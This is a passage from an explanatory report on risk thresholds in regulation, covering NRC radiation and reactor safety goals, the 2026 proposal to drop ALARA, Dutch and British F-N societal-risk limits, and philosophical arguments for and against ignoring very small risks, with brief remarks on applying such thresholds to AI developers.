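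According to the Roanoke Times, Congressman George Miller announced that his subcommittee would question the commissioners about the policy at a hearing on 27 July 1990. Opposition grew, and NRC (1993) describes what followed. The agency began talks in February 1991 to find a consensus on waste, suspended the whole policy in July, and gave up on the talks in December because it could not get all the affected groups to take part. Congress revoked the policy and an earlier version from 1986 in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. Whipple had suggested in 1987 that public acceptance might be the most important factor in whether regulators could use a negligible-risk cutoff.

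The public might still accept a different cutoff, since this one was hundreds of times looser than the chemical standard and overrode the states. Congress took away the general threshold that the NRC could have applied to any practice, but left the agency its older power to exempt materials case by case. That power allows Americans to buy smoke detectors that contain a little radioactive material.

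### Safety goals for reactor accidents

Dose limits work well for routine releases, which inspectors can measure. A reactor accident may never happen, so a regulator can only estimate its probability. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety urged it to decide how small that probability should be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the work that followed, from the committee's first proposal in 1980 through a two-year trial to the final policy of August 1986.

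The policy starts from the principle that people should bear "no significant additional risk" from living near a nuclear plant. The NRC interpreted this as one-tenth of one percent of the risks they already face, and applied it twice:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
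- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Other accidents killed about 1 in 2,000 Americans a year, so the first goal works out at a risk of about 1 in 2 million a year, half of HSE's negligible-risk cutoff. One-fifth of Americans die of solid cancers, and a thousandth of that gives the second goal, a lifetime risk of roughly 1 in 5,000, or about 1 in 350,000 a year. That lifetime risk is 200 times the FDA's cutoff for a carcinogen in beef. The FDA chose an absolute number, whereas the NRC chose a fraction of existing risk, and cancer is so common that even a tiny fraction of that risk is fairly large.

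The NRC meant the cancer goal to protect society as a whole, but its advisers pointed out that it is another individual-risk goal. It does not depend on how many people a plant could harm, so a reactor beside a city and one in a desert would pass or fail at the same average risk. The trial version of the goal averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, including many distant residents whose very low exposure would have brought the average down. The final version uses 10 miles because most of the significant exposure would occur there.

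A plant that misses one of these goals does not automatically lose its licence. The NRC stated that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, and that its staff should not grant or refuse a licence based on the goals alone. HSE's limit for the public is 200 times higher than the prompt-death goal, but HSE does not normally allow operators to exceed it. The NRC's trial policy left out sabotage because nobody had a basis for measuring its probability.

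To check a plant against the goals, engineers must estimate how often the reactor core would melt, whether the containment building would hold, where the wind would carry the radiation and who would be there. Each step adds uncertainty, so the advisory committee recommended targets for the first two. A core should melt less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and fewer than one melt in ten should lead to a large release. A plant that only just met both targets would have a large release about once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as the one in a million that the NRC suggested as a guideline in its policy.

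### The American dispute over low doses

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. In the order, he criticised the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics. He also told the agency to consider "determinate" limits, which are fixed doses below which regulators would assume no harm and ask for few further precautions.

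The NRC had already received three petitions in 2015 to abandon the linear model, based partly on the theory that low doses are good for people. The petitioners wanted a public limit of 100 mSv a year, a hundred times the present one. The agency rejected the petitions in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for the theory and no major scientific body that supported it as a basis for regulation.

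The NRC's answer to the president, a rule it proposed in July 2026, was more accommodating, but it kept the linear model because no alternative had enough scientific support to regulate by. The NRC also rejected determinate limits for cancer. A recent review had concluded that if a safe threshold exists, it is no higher than 10 mSv, well below the 50 mSv that American workers may receive in a year. A limit for workers based on such a threshold would therefore have to be stricter than the current one.

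The NRC does propose to remove ALARA. In its place, plants and hospitals would have to take specified steps as workers' doses rise towards the limit. Public comments closed on 31 August, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. Until then, the NRC's existing requirements remain in force. The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors and those of some contractors, has already dropped ALARA, according to McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

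NRC (2026) stressed that the dose limits for workers and the public would stay the same. The standard limits would, but under the proposal companies could apply for higher public limits case by case, and workers could exceed some annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within bounds. The NRC would also raise the dose figure it uses to control radioactive releases from plants. Critics read the new figure of 0.25 mSv as permission to release more. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT, 2026) reported that an NRC official told a public meeting the figure only determines when a plant must report its releases.

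The NRC argues that ALARA has no stopping point. The principle requires plants to take only reasonable steps, but the agency says that inspectors and companies have come to treat any available reduction as compulsory, and that many plants spend far more to avoid a given dose than the NRC considers worthwhile. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a second rule on top of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, in an interview described in Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). He does not expect much to change at existing large reactors but thinks that companies designing smaller ones could move faster. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes that current licence holders could keep their existing programmes.

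The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the agency contradicted itself. It reaffirmed the linear model, in which every dose carries some risk, but discarded the principle that follows from it, that doses below the limit are still worth reducing. Katy Huff, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, argued before the proposal came out that weaker rules without new research would not speed up nuclear power. She wrote that the commissioners "need better data before they act" (quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations*, 2026).

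The objection has merit because regulators never meant the limits to work alone. Under the linear model, a member of the public who receives 1 mSv a year faces a risk 50 times HSE's cutoff for negligible risk. The British scheme would place that risk well inside the tolerable band, where the operator must keep looking for reasonable ways to reduce it. The NRC expects its remaining rules and the industry's habits to keep doses low. It may be right about existing plants, which already have the equipment and training, but new companies have not yet formed those habits.

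The NRC's complaint about wasteful precautions is plausible too, but it expects the whole rule to save industry only about $9.5 million a year and regulators about $1 million. It says it could not quantify every benefit. Still, those savings are very small for a change meant to remove an obstacle to nuclear power, and a clearer definition of "reasonable" might have achieved much of them. The agency considered clarifying ALARA instead of abolishing it, but concluded that a clarification would not change how people applied the principle for long.

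## Limits on accidents that kill many people at once

The American nuclear safety goals limit the risk to an average person living near a reactor. A regulator who used only such limits would have to treat the following two hypothetical activities alike.

Suppose 10 million people take a medicine, and each has a one-in-a-million chance every year of a fatal reaction, independent of everyone else's. About 10 people die each year, and in roughly 39 years out of 40 the toll is between 4 and 17. Now suppose 10 million people live below a dam that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of bursting and killing them all. The dam will probably kill nobody for thousands of years, but there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that it kills all 10 million within a century.

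In both cases, individual risk is one in a million a year and population risk is 10 expected deaths a year (10 million × 0.000001). Only the societal risk differs, because the medicine kills people one at a time, whereas the dam would kill either no one or all 10 million people at once.

### How to build and read an F-N curve

Engineers show societal risk on an F-N curve, a graph of how often they expect accidents that kill N or more people, plotted against N. To draw one, they list the accidents that could happen at a site and estimate the yearly frequency and death toll of each. Take a hypothetical chemical works with three possible accidents:

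- a fire that kills 5 people, with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year
- an explosion that kills 50, with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year
- a toxic cloud that kills 500, with a frequency of 1 in 1 million a year

The height of the curve at any N is the combined frequency of all accidents that kill at least N people. At N = 5, all three accidents count, for a total of 1,101 in a million a year. At N = 50, the fire drops out, leaving 101 in a million, and at N = 500 only the toxic cloud remains, at 1 in a million. The curve therefore steps down from left to right. Because the numbers cover a wide range, both axes normally use logarithmic scales, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same distance.

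Adding up the curve's height at N = 1, 2, 3 and so on also gives the population risk, which is the expected number of deaths a year. Here it is 0.0105, or about one death every 95 years. The dam's curve would be a flat line at one in a million from 1 death to 10 million. The medicine's would be a single point, at ten one-death events a year.

F-N charts are the most common form of societal-risk limit in dam safety, according to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, although the US Bureau of Reclamation uses a variant called an f-N chart. Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to try risk thresholds, and they list F-N diagrams as one way to display them.

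A regulator sets a limit by drawing a line on the graph that a site's curve should not cross. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives the general formula:

F(N) = C / N^a

C sets the height of the line, and a sets how steeply it falls. If a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and if a = 2, it must be a hundred times rarer. Høj shows in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency multiplied by deaths is the same at every point on a line with a = 1. A single possible accident therefore faces the same limit on expected deaths whatever its size. Engineers call a line with a = 1 "risk neutral" and a steeper one "risk averse".

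### The Dutch and British figures

The Dutch figures appear in the *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), a decree on the safety of people living near sites that handle dangerous substances. They are a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for accidents killing 10 or more people, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in 1 billion for 1,000 or more. These values fit the formula with C = 0.001 and a = 2.

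Britain has published a limit for only one size of accident. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is a chance of 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure is based on a decision about Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and chemical installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed studies of the danger to people living there, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE then used that decision as a guide to what society would tolerate elsewhere.

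HSE's criterion is a single point, so read literally it sets the same maximum frequency for an accident that kills 50 people and one that kills 10 million. The hypothetical dam would easily satisfy it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites and since withdrawn, addressed this by assuming a line through the point with a = 1, which gives C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01.

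The table compares the two lines. The Dutch value for 50 deaths and the British values for 10, 100 and 1,000 are calculated from the formulas.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch value (0.001 / N²) | British limit (0.01 / N) | British ÷ Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year | 100 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million a year | 1 in 5,000 a year | 500 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1,000 |
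| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | 10,000 |

The hypothetical chemical works would pass the British test at every point, but it would exceed the Dutch value for 50 deaths by a factor of about 250.

Part of this gap exists because the British line marks the level above which a risk is intolerable, whereas the Dutch values indicate when a risk is small enough. HSE's guidance for inspectors also assumed that societal risk would be broadly acceptable below a second line, a hundred times lower. At 10 deaths, that lower line is 1 in 100,000 a year, the same as the Dutch figure. At 1,000 deaths, it is 1 in 10 million, still a hundred times the Dutch figure, only because the Dutch line is steeper.

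Under a steep limit line, the allowed frequency soon falls to levels, such as once in a billion years, that engineers can only estimate with models, as they do for reactor accidents. HSE told its inspectors that the inputs to its own simpler models could be very uncertain, and to treat the results as a rough indication of the level of risk.

The lines give stranger results when extended far beyond the accidents they were meant for. At 10 million deaths, the British formula would allow a frequency of 1 in 1 billion a year, and the dam would exceed that limit by a factor of 1,000. The medicine would exceed the limit for one death by the same factor, because the line is risk-neutral. The Dutch formula would put the dam 100 billion times over the limit but would not cover the medicine, because its values start at 10 deaths. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial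 sites and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

### Should a large accident count for more?

The argument for a steep line is that a disaster does harm beyond the deaths. If an explosion kills 1,000 people in a town of 5,000, the survivors may also lose their employers, their school and most of the people who would have helped them recover. A hospital that could treat a few burns patients each week may receive hundreds in one night, and some patients will die who would otherwise have lived. The same number of deaths scattered across a country over several years would cause as much grief, but its towns and hospitals would keep working.

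Disasters also affect people far away. HSE's guidance lists public outcry and loss of confidence in the regulator among the consequences that a death count leaves out. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes a policy that companies' safety spending should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

The main argument against giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people is that each life has equal value. A person who dies alone in a car crash loses as much as one of a thousand people killed in an explosion. A regulator who gives extra weight to explosions will sometimes spend money on preventing them when the same money would have saved more people on the roads.

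The Dutch line gives large accidents much more weight than their death tolls alone would. It allows accidents that kill 100 people to happen a hundred times as often as accidents that kill 1,000. One accident with 1,000 deaths therefore counts as much as a hundred accidents with 100 deaths each, or 10,000 deaths in all. To justify this weighting, the wider damage from the single disaster would have to be as bad as another 9,000 deaths. That is hard to believe of an explosion at a chemical plant, though it might be true of an event that destroyed a country's government or food supply.

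Most of the wider damage from an accident can be counted directly. A regulator could estimate the cost of rebuilding a town or the number of patients a hospital would have to turn away, and add these to the deaths instead of multiplying the deaths by a factor meant to cover everything. This would be harder for lost trust, which nobody knows how to price. HSE's inspectors eventually moved away from giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people. Their guidance reports that researchers had questioned this practice, and recommends using the expected number of deaths to judge how thoroughly a company must show that it has done enough to reduce the risk.

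However, the medicine and the dam each cause 10 expected deaths a year, so they are equally bad by that measure. Anyone who thinks the dam is worse must either give extra weight to the size of an accident or count something besides deaths, such as the loss of the city.

### How F-N limits can contradict themselves

A regulator who wants to give large accidents more weight may still have reason not to use a line on a graph. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. The problem is that a site fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, however far below the line it runs elsewhere. Some hypothetical examples, all using the British line of 0.01 / N, illustrate this.

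Suppose the only possible accident at a chlorine plant would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1.2 in 10,000 a year. The limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 10,000 a year, so the plant fails. A nearby refinery could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve stays just under the limit throughout. The refinery passes, although its expected toll is about 0.075 deaths a year, about six times the chlorine plant's 0.012. The chlorine plant's curve is higher than the refinery's only between 84 and 100 deaths, and only slightly.

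A line can also reverse a choice for an irrelevant reason. Suppose a company is choosing between two designs for a storage tank:

- Design A has an 8 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people. The limit is 10 in 10,000.
- Design B has a 0.9 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people. The limit is 1 in 10,000.

Both designs pass, but A has more room to spare and a lower expected toll, 0.008 deaths a year against 0.009. The site also has a pipeline with a 5 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 10 people, whichever tank the company builds. With design A, the combined frequency of accidents killing 10 or more is 13 in 10,000, so the site fails. With design B, it is 5.9 in 10,000, and the frequency of accidents killing 100 remains 0.9 in 10,000, so the site passes. The company would therefore have to choose the tank with the higher expected toll because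 of the pipeline.

Evans and Verlander prefer the statistical decision theory rule of minimising the expected disutility, or average harm, from accidents. The regulator scores each possible accident by how bad it would be, multiplies that score by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. If two designs share a pipeline, the pipeline adds the same amount to both totals and cannot change which design is better.

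This rule still allows extra weight for large accidents. If the score is the number of deaths, the medicine and the dam both score 10 a year. If the score is the number of deaths raised to the power 1.2, the medicine still scores 10, but the dam scores about 250. With a power of 2, the dam scores 100 million. The method is consistent whichever power the regulator chooses, but the result depends almost entirely on that choice. HSE says there are no generally agreed weights even for simpler comparisons, such as the death of a child against that of an elderly person. A total score also doesn't show how much harm is too much, so a regulator would still have to set a limit or compare the harm with the cost of preventing it.

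F-N limits, like limits on individual risk, apply to each site separately. HSE counts all the chemical units that one company controls in one place as a single activity. A complex with a 1 in 3,000 yearly chance of an accident killing 50 people would exceed HSE's limit. If two companies each owned half of it and each half had a 1 in 6,000 chance, both halves would meet the limit, although the neighbours would be no safer. A country with a hundred sites exactly at the limit could expect such an accident every 50 years.

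HSE admits that the technique has drawbacks but says it has proved helpful "in the absence of much else". That is a fair reason to use a line to pick out sites that need a closer look, but it would do little to justify closing a site merely because its curve crossed the line.

### Which limits are binding

Neither the Netherlands nor Britain has used its societal-risk figures as a strict legal limit. The Dutch decree did set a binding limit on individual risk. Authorities could not license a new site if it exposed someone in a nearby housing area, school or hospital to a risk of death above one in a million a year, calculated as if the person were there all the time without protection.

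For societal risk, which Dutch law calls group risk, the authorities only had to compare a site with the three published values and justify their decision. They had to state how many people were nearby, what could reduce the risk, how well the emergency services could respond and whether people could get themselves to safety. They also had to let the regional fire service advise them. According to the explanatory note in Staatsblad, the government kept the values out of the law because a fixed number, or a maximum population density, would be difficult to apply in land-use plans.

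In January 2024 the Netherlands stopped requiring the group-risk calculation. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, by the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, explains that the individual limit stays but "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds replace the group-risk test. For most industrial sites, the edge of an attention area is the distance at which the heat, blast or poison reaching someone indoors falls to a set level. Authorities must still consider group risk when they allow building in these areas.

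The *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid*, a 2026 draft decree from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, gives the government's reasons. The old method reduced safety to an abstract curve, which officials often calculated too late to change a building plan. It also ignored some useful precautions, such as turning a building so that its escape routes face away from the hazard, or providing good access for fire engines. But some authorities have kept the old values. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024) still tells planners to calculate group risk where a development might push it above those values.

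In Britain, HSE's guidance for inspectors was much less strict about societal risk than about individual risk. If a risk was high only because many people might die together, HSE would not force the company to reduce it. Companies were to adopt cheap precautions voluntarily and make larger improvements when old equipment needed replacing. HSE later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded its figure of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident harming 50 or more people.

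HSE is stricter about new housing near such sites, because refusing permission to build costs far less than altering a plant that already has neighbours. It generally advises against significant housing developments where the individual risk exceeds 10 in a million a year, and does not object on safety grounds where the risk is below 1 in a million a year. Between those levels, it also considers how many people would live there and how vulnerable they are.

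## Arguments for and against ignoring very small risks

Regulators have mostly chosen their negligible-risk cutoffs for practical reasons. Several philosophers think no cutoff can be justified.

Supporters of such a cutoff hold that a decision-maker may ignore a risk, or treat it quite differently from other risks, if it is small enough. They disagree about what has to be small. The philosopher Martin Peterson (2002) applies the cutoff to the probability of the harm, however severe the harm would be. Fiksel (1985) applies it to the expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the severity. The difference matters for disasters. A one-in-a-billion chance of an accident that kills a million people is far below a one-in-a-million cutoff on probability, but its expected harm is the same as that of a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person.

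Adler's wider definition covers any rule that makes a decision depend on whether the probability of some outcome is below a low threshold. The US Army Corps of Engineers has applied such a rule to many levees, designing them to hold back the "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance each year of being exceeded, and ignoring higher floods. Over 30 years, a town behind such a levee has about a 26% chance of a flood that the designers ignored.

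### Where to put the cutoff

Peterson examined four ways of setting the cutoff, and Lundgren and Stefánsson build on his criticisms. The simplest of the four is a specific number, such as a lifetime risk of 1 in a million. Peterson objected that any number is arbitrary, because nobody can explain why a regulator should ignore a risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. The FDA's difficulty in choosing between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 supports his objection. But speed limits are arbitrary in the same way and are still useful, so the objection is serious only for someone who believes that the number marks a real difference between risks.

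Another suggestion is to ignore a risk if nobody could ever tell whether the harm had happened. Hansson (1999) gives a counterexample in *The Moral Significance of Indetectable Effects*. Three substances each raise a person's chance of death by half a percentage point: A from almost zero to 0.5%, B from 1% to 1.5%, and C from 10% to 10.5%. Suppose each reaches 10,000 people.

- A kills about 50 people. Hardly anyone would otherwise have died this way, so doctors can identify the victims.
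- B raises the number of deaths from about 100 to 150. Statisticians can tell that B killed about 50 people, but not which ones.
- C raises the number from about 1,000 to 1,050. Chance alone often moves such a total by 30 or more, so nobody could be confident that C had killed anyone.

A regulator who ignored undetectable harm would act on A and ignore C, although the two are equally deadly. Adler adds that proof of causation matters more to courts, which deal with deaths after they happen, than to regulators, who try to prevent them.

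Other writers would ignore a man-made risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. Weinberg reasoned similarly when he proposed disregarding radiation doses that are small compared with the natural background. Peterson replied that some natural risks, such as radon, are far from negligible, and that many man-made risks have no natural counterpart. Lundgren and Stefánsson add that a risk being natural does not show that anyone ought to put up with it.

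Peterson concluded that there is no exact point at which a risk becomes negligible, although many risks clearly are or are not. This would explain why people disagree about whether a risk of one in a million is negligible, while nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is.

Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even the clear cases depend on how many people are exposed. If the world had 100 billion billion inhabitants, a one-in-a-trillion risk to each would kill about 100 million of them. Finkel and Johnson (2023), in *At last, empirical elicitations of the magnitudes of those risks (and costs!)*, answer that the world has only about 8 billion people. With that population, the expected number of deaths would be 0.008. This defends Peterson's example but not his principle, because a one-in-a-million risk to each of those 8 billion people would kill about 8,000.

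### One town or the whole country

If the cutoff has to depend on the number of people exposed, somebody must decide which people to count. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that this leads to a dilemma:

1. Whether a risk is negligible depends on how many people it threatens.
2. The same risk can therefore be negligible for each of many small groups but not for all of them together.
3. A death that is almost certain to happen cannot be negligible, so a regulator has to consider the whole population.
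4. The whole population includes people who will be exposed in future, alongside whatever other risks regulators have allowed by then. Nobody can calculate that total.

Regulators who apply a cutoff locally can end up ignoring a near-certain death, but a cutoff applied to everyone over time is unusable. If regulators may choose either approach, they can reach contradictory conclusions about the same risk.

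Suppose a solvent reaches 100 towns of 100,000 people and gives each resident a one-in-a-million chance of death. Each town has about a 10% chance of losing anyone, so its council might reasonably decide to ignore the risk. But if every council does so, the country ignores an expected ten deaths, and the chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 22,000. AI developers could make the same mistake if each considered only its own models.

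Finkel and Johnson reject the third premise, arguing that a cutoff concerns a probability that everyone faces, not the certain death of any one person. Each resident does face only a probability, but not knowing in advance who will die does not make the ten deaths any less likely. Under the premise, a government could still accept the ten deaths if the solvent were useful enough, as long as it counted them.

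The fourth premise is weaker, because a regulator may not need an exact total. The FDA needed only a rough upper limit on how many substances there would be to set its strict cutoff for each one. Still, a cutoff depends on such forecasts more than ordinary weighing of costs and benefits does. If risks simply add up, a regulator can compare the solvent's ten deaths with the cost of preventing them without knowing what else will come on the market. But before it can treat the solvent as one of a group of risks too small to matter, it has to estimate how many risks are in the group.

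Aven and Seif (2021) defended the cutoff as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice" (quoted in Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*). Their defence appeals to the strength of the knowledge behind a probability. Suppose someone has excellent evidence that one coin is fair, and knows only that another has either two heads or two tails. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both coins, but the evidence behind the first figure is much better. On this view, a regulator might ignore a one-in-a-million risk calculated from a long record of deaths, but not one extrapolated from studies of rats.

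This would be a sensible safeguard against low estimates that are mostly guesswork. But Lundgren and Stefánsson had already argued that their objections apply to a cutoff set for any level of certainty. Even if everyone in the hundred towns knew that the risk was exactly one in a million, about ten people would still die.

### Two kinds of paint

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to cutoffs that remove small risks from consideration completely. They imagine a committee choosing between two paints for a playground. The paints are equally good, except that paint B contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. In the table, a higher number means a better result.

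| Paint | State 1 | State 2 | State 3: a child with the condition comes to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Paint A is at least as good as paint B whatever happens, and better in one case. Decision theorists say that A "statewise dominates" B, and most would agree that nobody should choose B. But if the probability of state 3 is below the cutoff, the committee has to ignore the last column. The paints then look equally good, and the committee may choose either.

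The objection applies to only some regulatory cutoffs. British employers must still take reasonably practicable precautions below HSE's figure, so they could not ignore a safer paint that cost nothing extra. The FDA's rule for livestock drugs is closer to what Lundgren and Stefánsson have in mind, because it treats meat that passes the test as having "no residue".

A cutoff can also rule out cheap precautions. Mumpower pointed out in 1986 that some measures against tiny risks are worth their cost. He also noted that if tiny risks are sufficiently more expensive to eliminate than larger ones, ignoring them may lead to the same decisions as a full comparison of costs and benefits. Whether this is true will vary by hazard, and a regulator cannot tell from the size of the risk alone.

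### Adler's argument from expected welfare

Adler asks what a perfectly rational official with unlimited time would do. If the official's aim is to make people's lives go as well as possible, the standard answer is to choose the policy with the highest expected welfare. For any outcome O, such as a particular person getting cancer, the expected welfare of a policy is:

P(O) × W(O) + (1 − P(O)) × W(not O)

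P(O) is the probability of the outcome under that policy. W(O) and W(not O) are the expected welfare with and without the outcome. When the probability of cancer falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the weight on W(O) also falls a thousandfold. The weight never suddenly drops to zero, so the formula has no cutoff below which a risk is ignored.

The result is the same if the official gives extra weight to people who are badly off, or counts only health. Adler finds no cutoff in John Rawls's "maximin" rule either. Under that rule, people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Adler also rejects defences of cutoffs that appeal to individual rights.

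Adler had separately objected in 2005 that tests based on individual risk ignore how many people are exposed. A one-in-a-million test would reject a pollutant that exposes 1,000 people to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which amounts to 0.01 expected deaths. It would pass one that exposes 300 million people to a 1 in 2 million risk, which amounts to 150 expected deaths. Adler wanted agencies to base decisions on population risk or another measure that reflects the number of people exposed.

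Agencies already do this to some extent, as Travis and colleagues found. An example quoted in Shrader-Frechette (2024), *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, also gives a reason to look at individual risk separately. A policy would remove a 1 in 100 risk of death from 1,000 people, at a cost of $1 to each of 100 million others. It would save about ten lives for $100 million, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test if a life is worth $6 million, a figure that Adler uses. But Finkel and Johnson think it is wrong to leave anyone with a 1 in 100 risk so that other people can save a dollar.

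That is a good argument for an upper limit on individual risk, but it does little to support a negligible-risk cutoff. Each person below the cutoff faces only a small risk, but there may be so many of them that some will die.

### Saving time and restraining officials

No official can list every possible outcome of a policy, so Adler accepts that regulators need shortcuts and that a cutoff may be a good one. Suppose an agency has 1,000 chemicals to examine. A quick estimate of individual risk costs $10,000 per chemical, and a full analysis costs $500,000. If 900 chemicals fall below the cutoff, the agency fully analyzes only the other 100 and spends $60 million instead of $500 million.

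The $440 million saving is worthwhile only if full analyses of the 900 chemicals would have led to rules worth less than that, which the agency cannot know without doing the analyses. Adler complains that nobody has a theory of which short cuts are justified. Saving effort is not enough to justify one, since tossing a coin would save even more, and a cutoff of 1 in 10 would be far too high. He also warns that many improbable outcomes may together be fairly probable. If they also tend to be worse than the likely ones, ignoring them will make a policy look better than it is.

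Even without a general theory, an agency could test the cutoff by analysing 50 of the 900 chemicals, chosen at random, for $25 million. If none of them needed a rule, that would be fairly good evidence for the cutoff, although a few dangerous chemicals might still be among the rest. The NRC argued in 1990 that its staff could do more good by working on larger risks, and someone could have tested that claim in the same way.

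Another practical argument for a fixed cutoff is that it limits officials' discretion. Officials may favour the companies they regulate, or their agency's idea of the public good, and a broad weighing of costs and benefits gives them plenty of room to do so. Adler doubts that a cutoff would restrain them much. Checking whether a risk is below one in a million requires a risk assessment, which experts will often dispute, whereas anyone can check whether a president is at least 35 years old. The FDA's risk estimate for saccharin, for example, had a range wide enough to support almost any decision.

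An agency can give officials less freedom to choose a convenient answer by prescribing the method for estimating risk as well as the threshold, as the FDA did when it adopted straight-line extrapolation from animal data to zero dose. But officials must then use that method even where it is probably wrong.

### Ignoring abnormal outcomes

These practical defences apply to officials with limited time or doubtful motives. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith, 2022) argues that even an ideally rational person may ignore some risks. It begins with cases in which counting every outcome seems to give the wrong answer. In one, a stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens that, if he refuses, he will order a nuclear strike that would kill billions. The man does not believe the threat. But if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it is real, keeping the wallet results in several expected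 deaths, so counting every outcome implies that he ought to hand it over.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the same worry, that maximising expected utility may give implausible weight to tiny probabilities of vast harms such as human extinction. Adler treats the theory's lack of a cutoff as a reason not to use one, but for this reason the lack could instead be a fault in the theory.

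One way to ignore very small risks is to disregard every outcome below a certain probability and weigh the rest as usual. Smith objects that whether an outcome falls below the cutoff depends on how finely outcomes are divided. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls, half of them blue asbestos and half brown, and that the cutoff is 1 in 15,000. If he treats asbestos as one outcome, he has to consider it before drilling into a wall. If he lists blue and brown separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000 and he may ignore both. By dividing the outcomes finely enough, he could bring all of them below the cutoff and have nothing left to weigh.

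The other problem is a lottery in which someone draws a ticket from a barrel and kills an innocent person if the ticket is marked. With enough blank tickets, the probability of death falls below any cutoff. Smith thinks ignoring the possible death would still be deeply objectionable, although most people ignore a greater chance of killing someone when they drive to a pharmacy.

He therefore proposes to ignore abnormal outcomes rather than improbable ones. An outcome is abnormal, in his sense, if it would need a special explanation. If a driver kills someone on a short trip, something must have gone wrong, such as a brake failure, whereas the marked ticket coming up needs no special explanation, because some ticket had to. People may ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough, but they weigh the rest by probability as usual.

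The proposal also handles the asbestos case. Finding either kind of asbestos is exactly as abnormal as finding whichever kind is less abnormal, so dividing up the risk cannot make it negligible.

Smith himself describes a case that the theory handles badly. After an earthquake, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will fall if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested every support, so any failure would be abnormal, and under the theory the roof's collapse would be no less abnormal. If each support had an independent 2% chance of failing, the roof would have about a 33% chance of collapsing, yet the theory could still permit someone moving in to ignore that risk. Smith leaves this problem open, but he notes that a probability cutoff does no better if people treat each support's failure as a separate risk.

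Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, apply their paint example to this theory. If the children's condition is abnormal enough, the theory again allows the committee to treat the two paints as equal. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* offers two possible replies. One is to accept the result, since people who may ignore a risk may also treat the paints as equal. The other is to add a rule that breaks ties by counting every outcome, which would always favour paint A.

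The tie-breaking rule solves the problem as stated, but only for exact ties. If paint B were a penny cheaper, there would be no tie, and the committee could buy it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that abnormal risks can be common, severe and cheap to prevent. Thyroid deficiency is abnormal, but it is cheap to treat and can be fatal if untreated. Very high levels of radon in a building are more abnormal than ordinary levels, and more dangerous. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. A traveller with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the possibility of Lyme disease when booking a trip, but finding a bite could change that. A high radon level is not abnormal in his sense if we know only that levels are usually low, though it would be if tests had found the building safe.

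He accepts more generally that his theory sometimes lets people ignore extremely severe outcomes, and he thinks this is right. For example, someone driving to a grocery shop might conceivably hit a diplomat's car and prevent negotiations that would have averted a nuclear war. A sensible person ignores that possibility and chooses between shops by distance and price.

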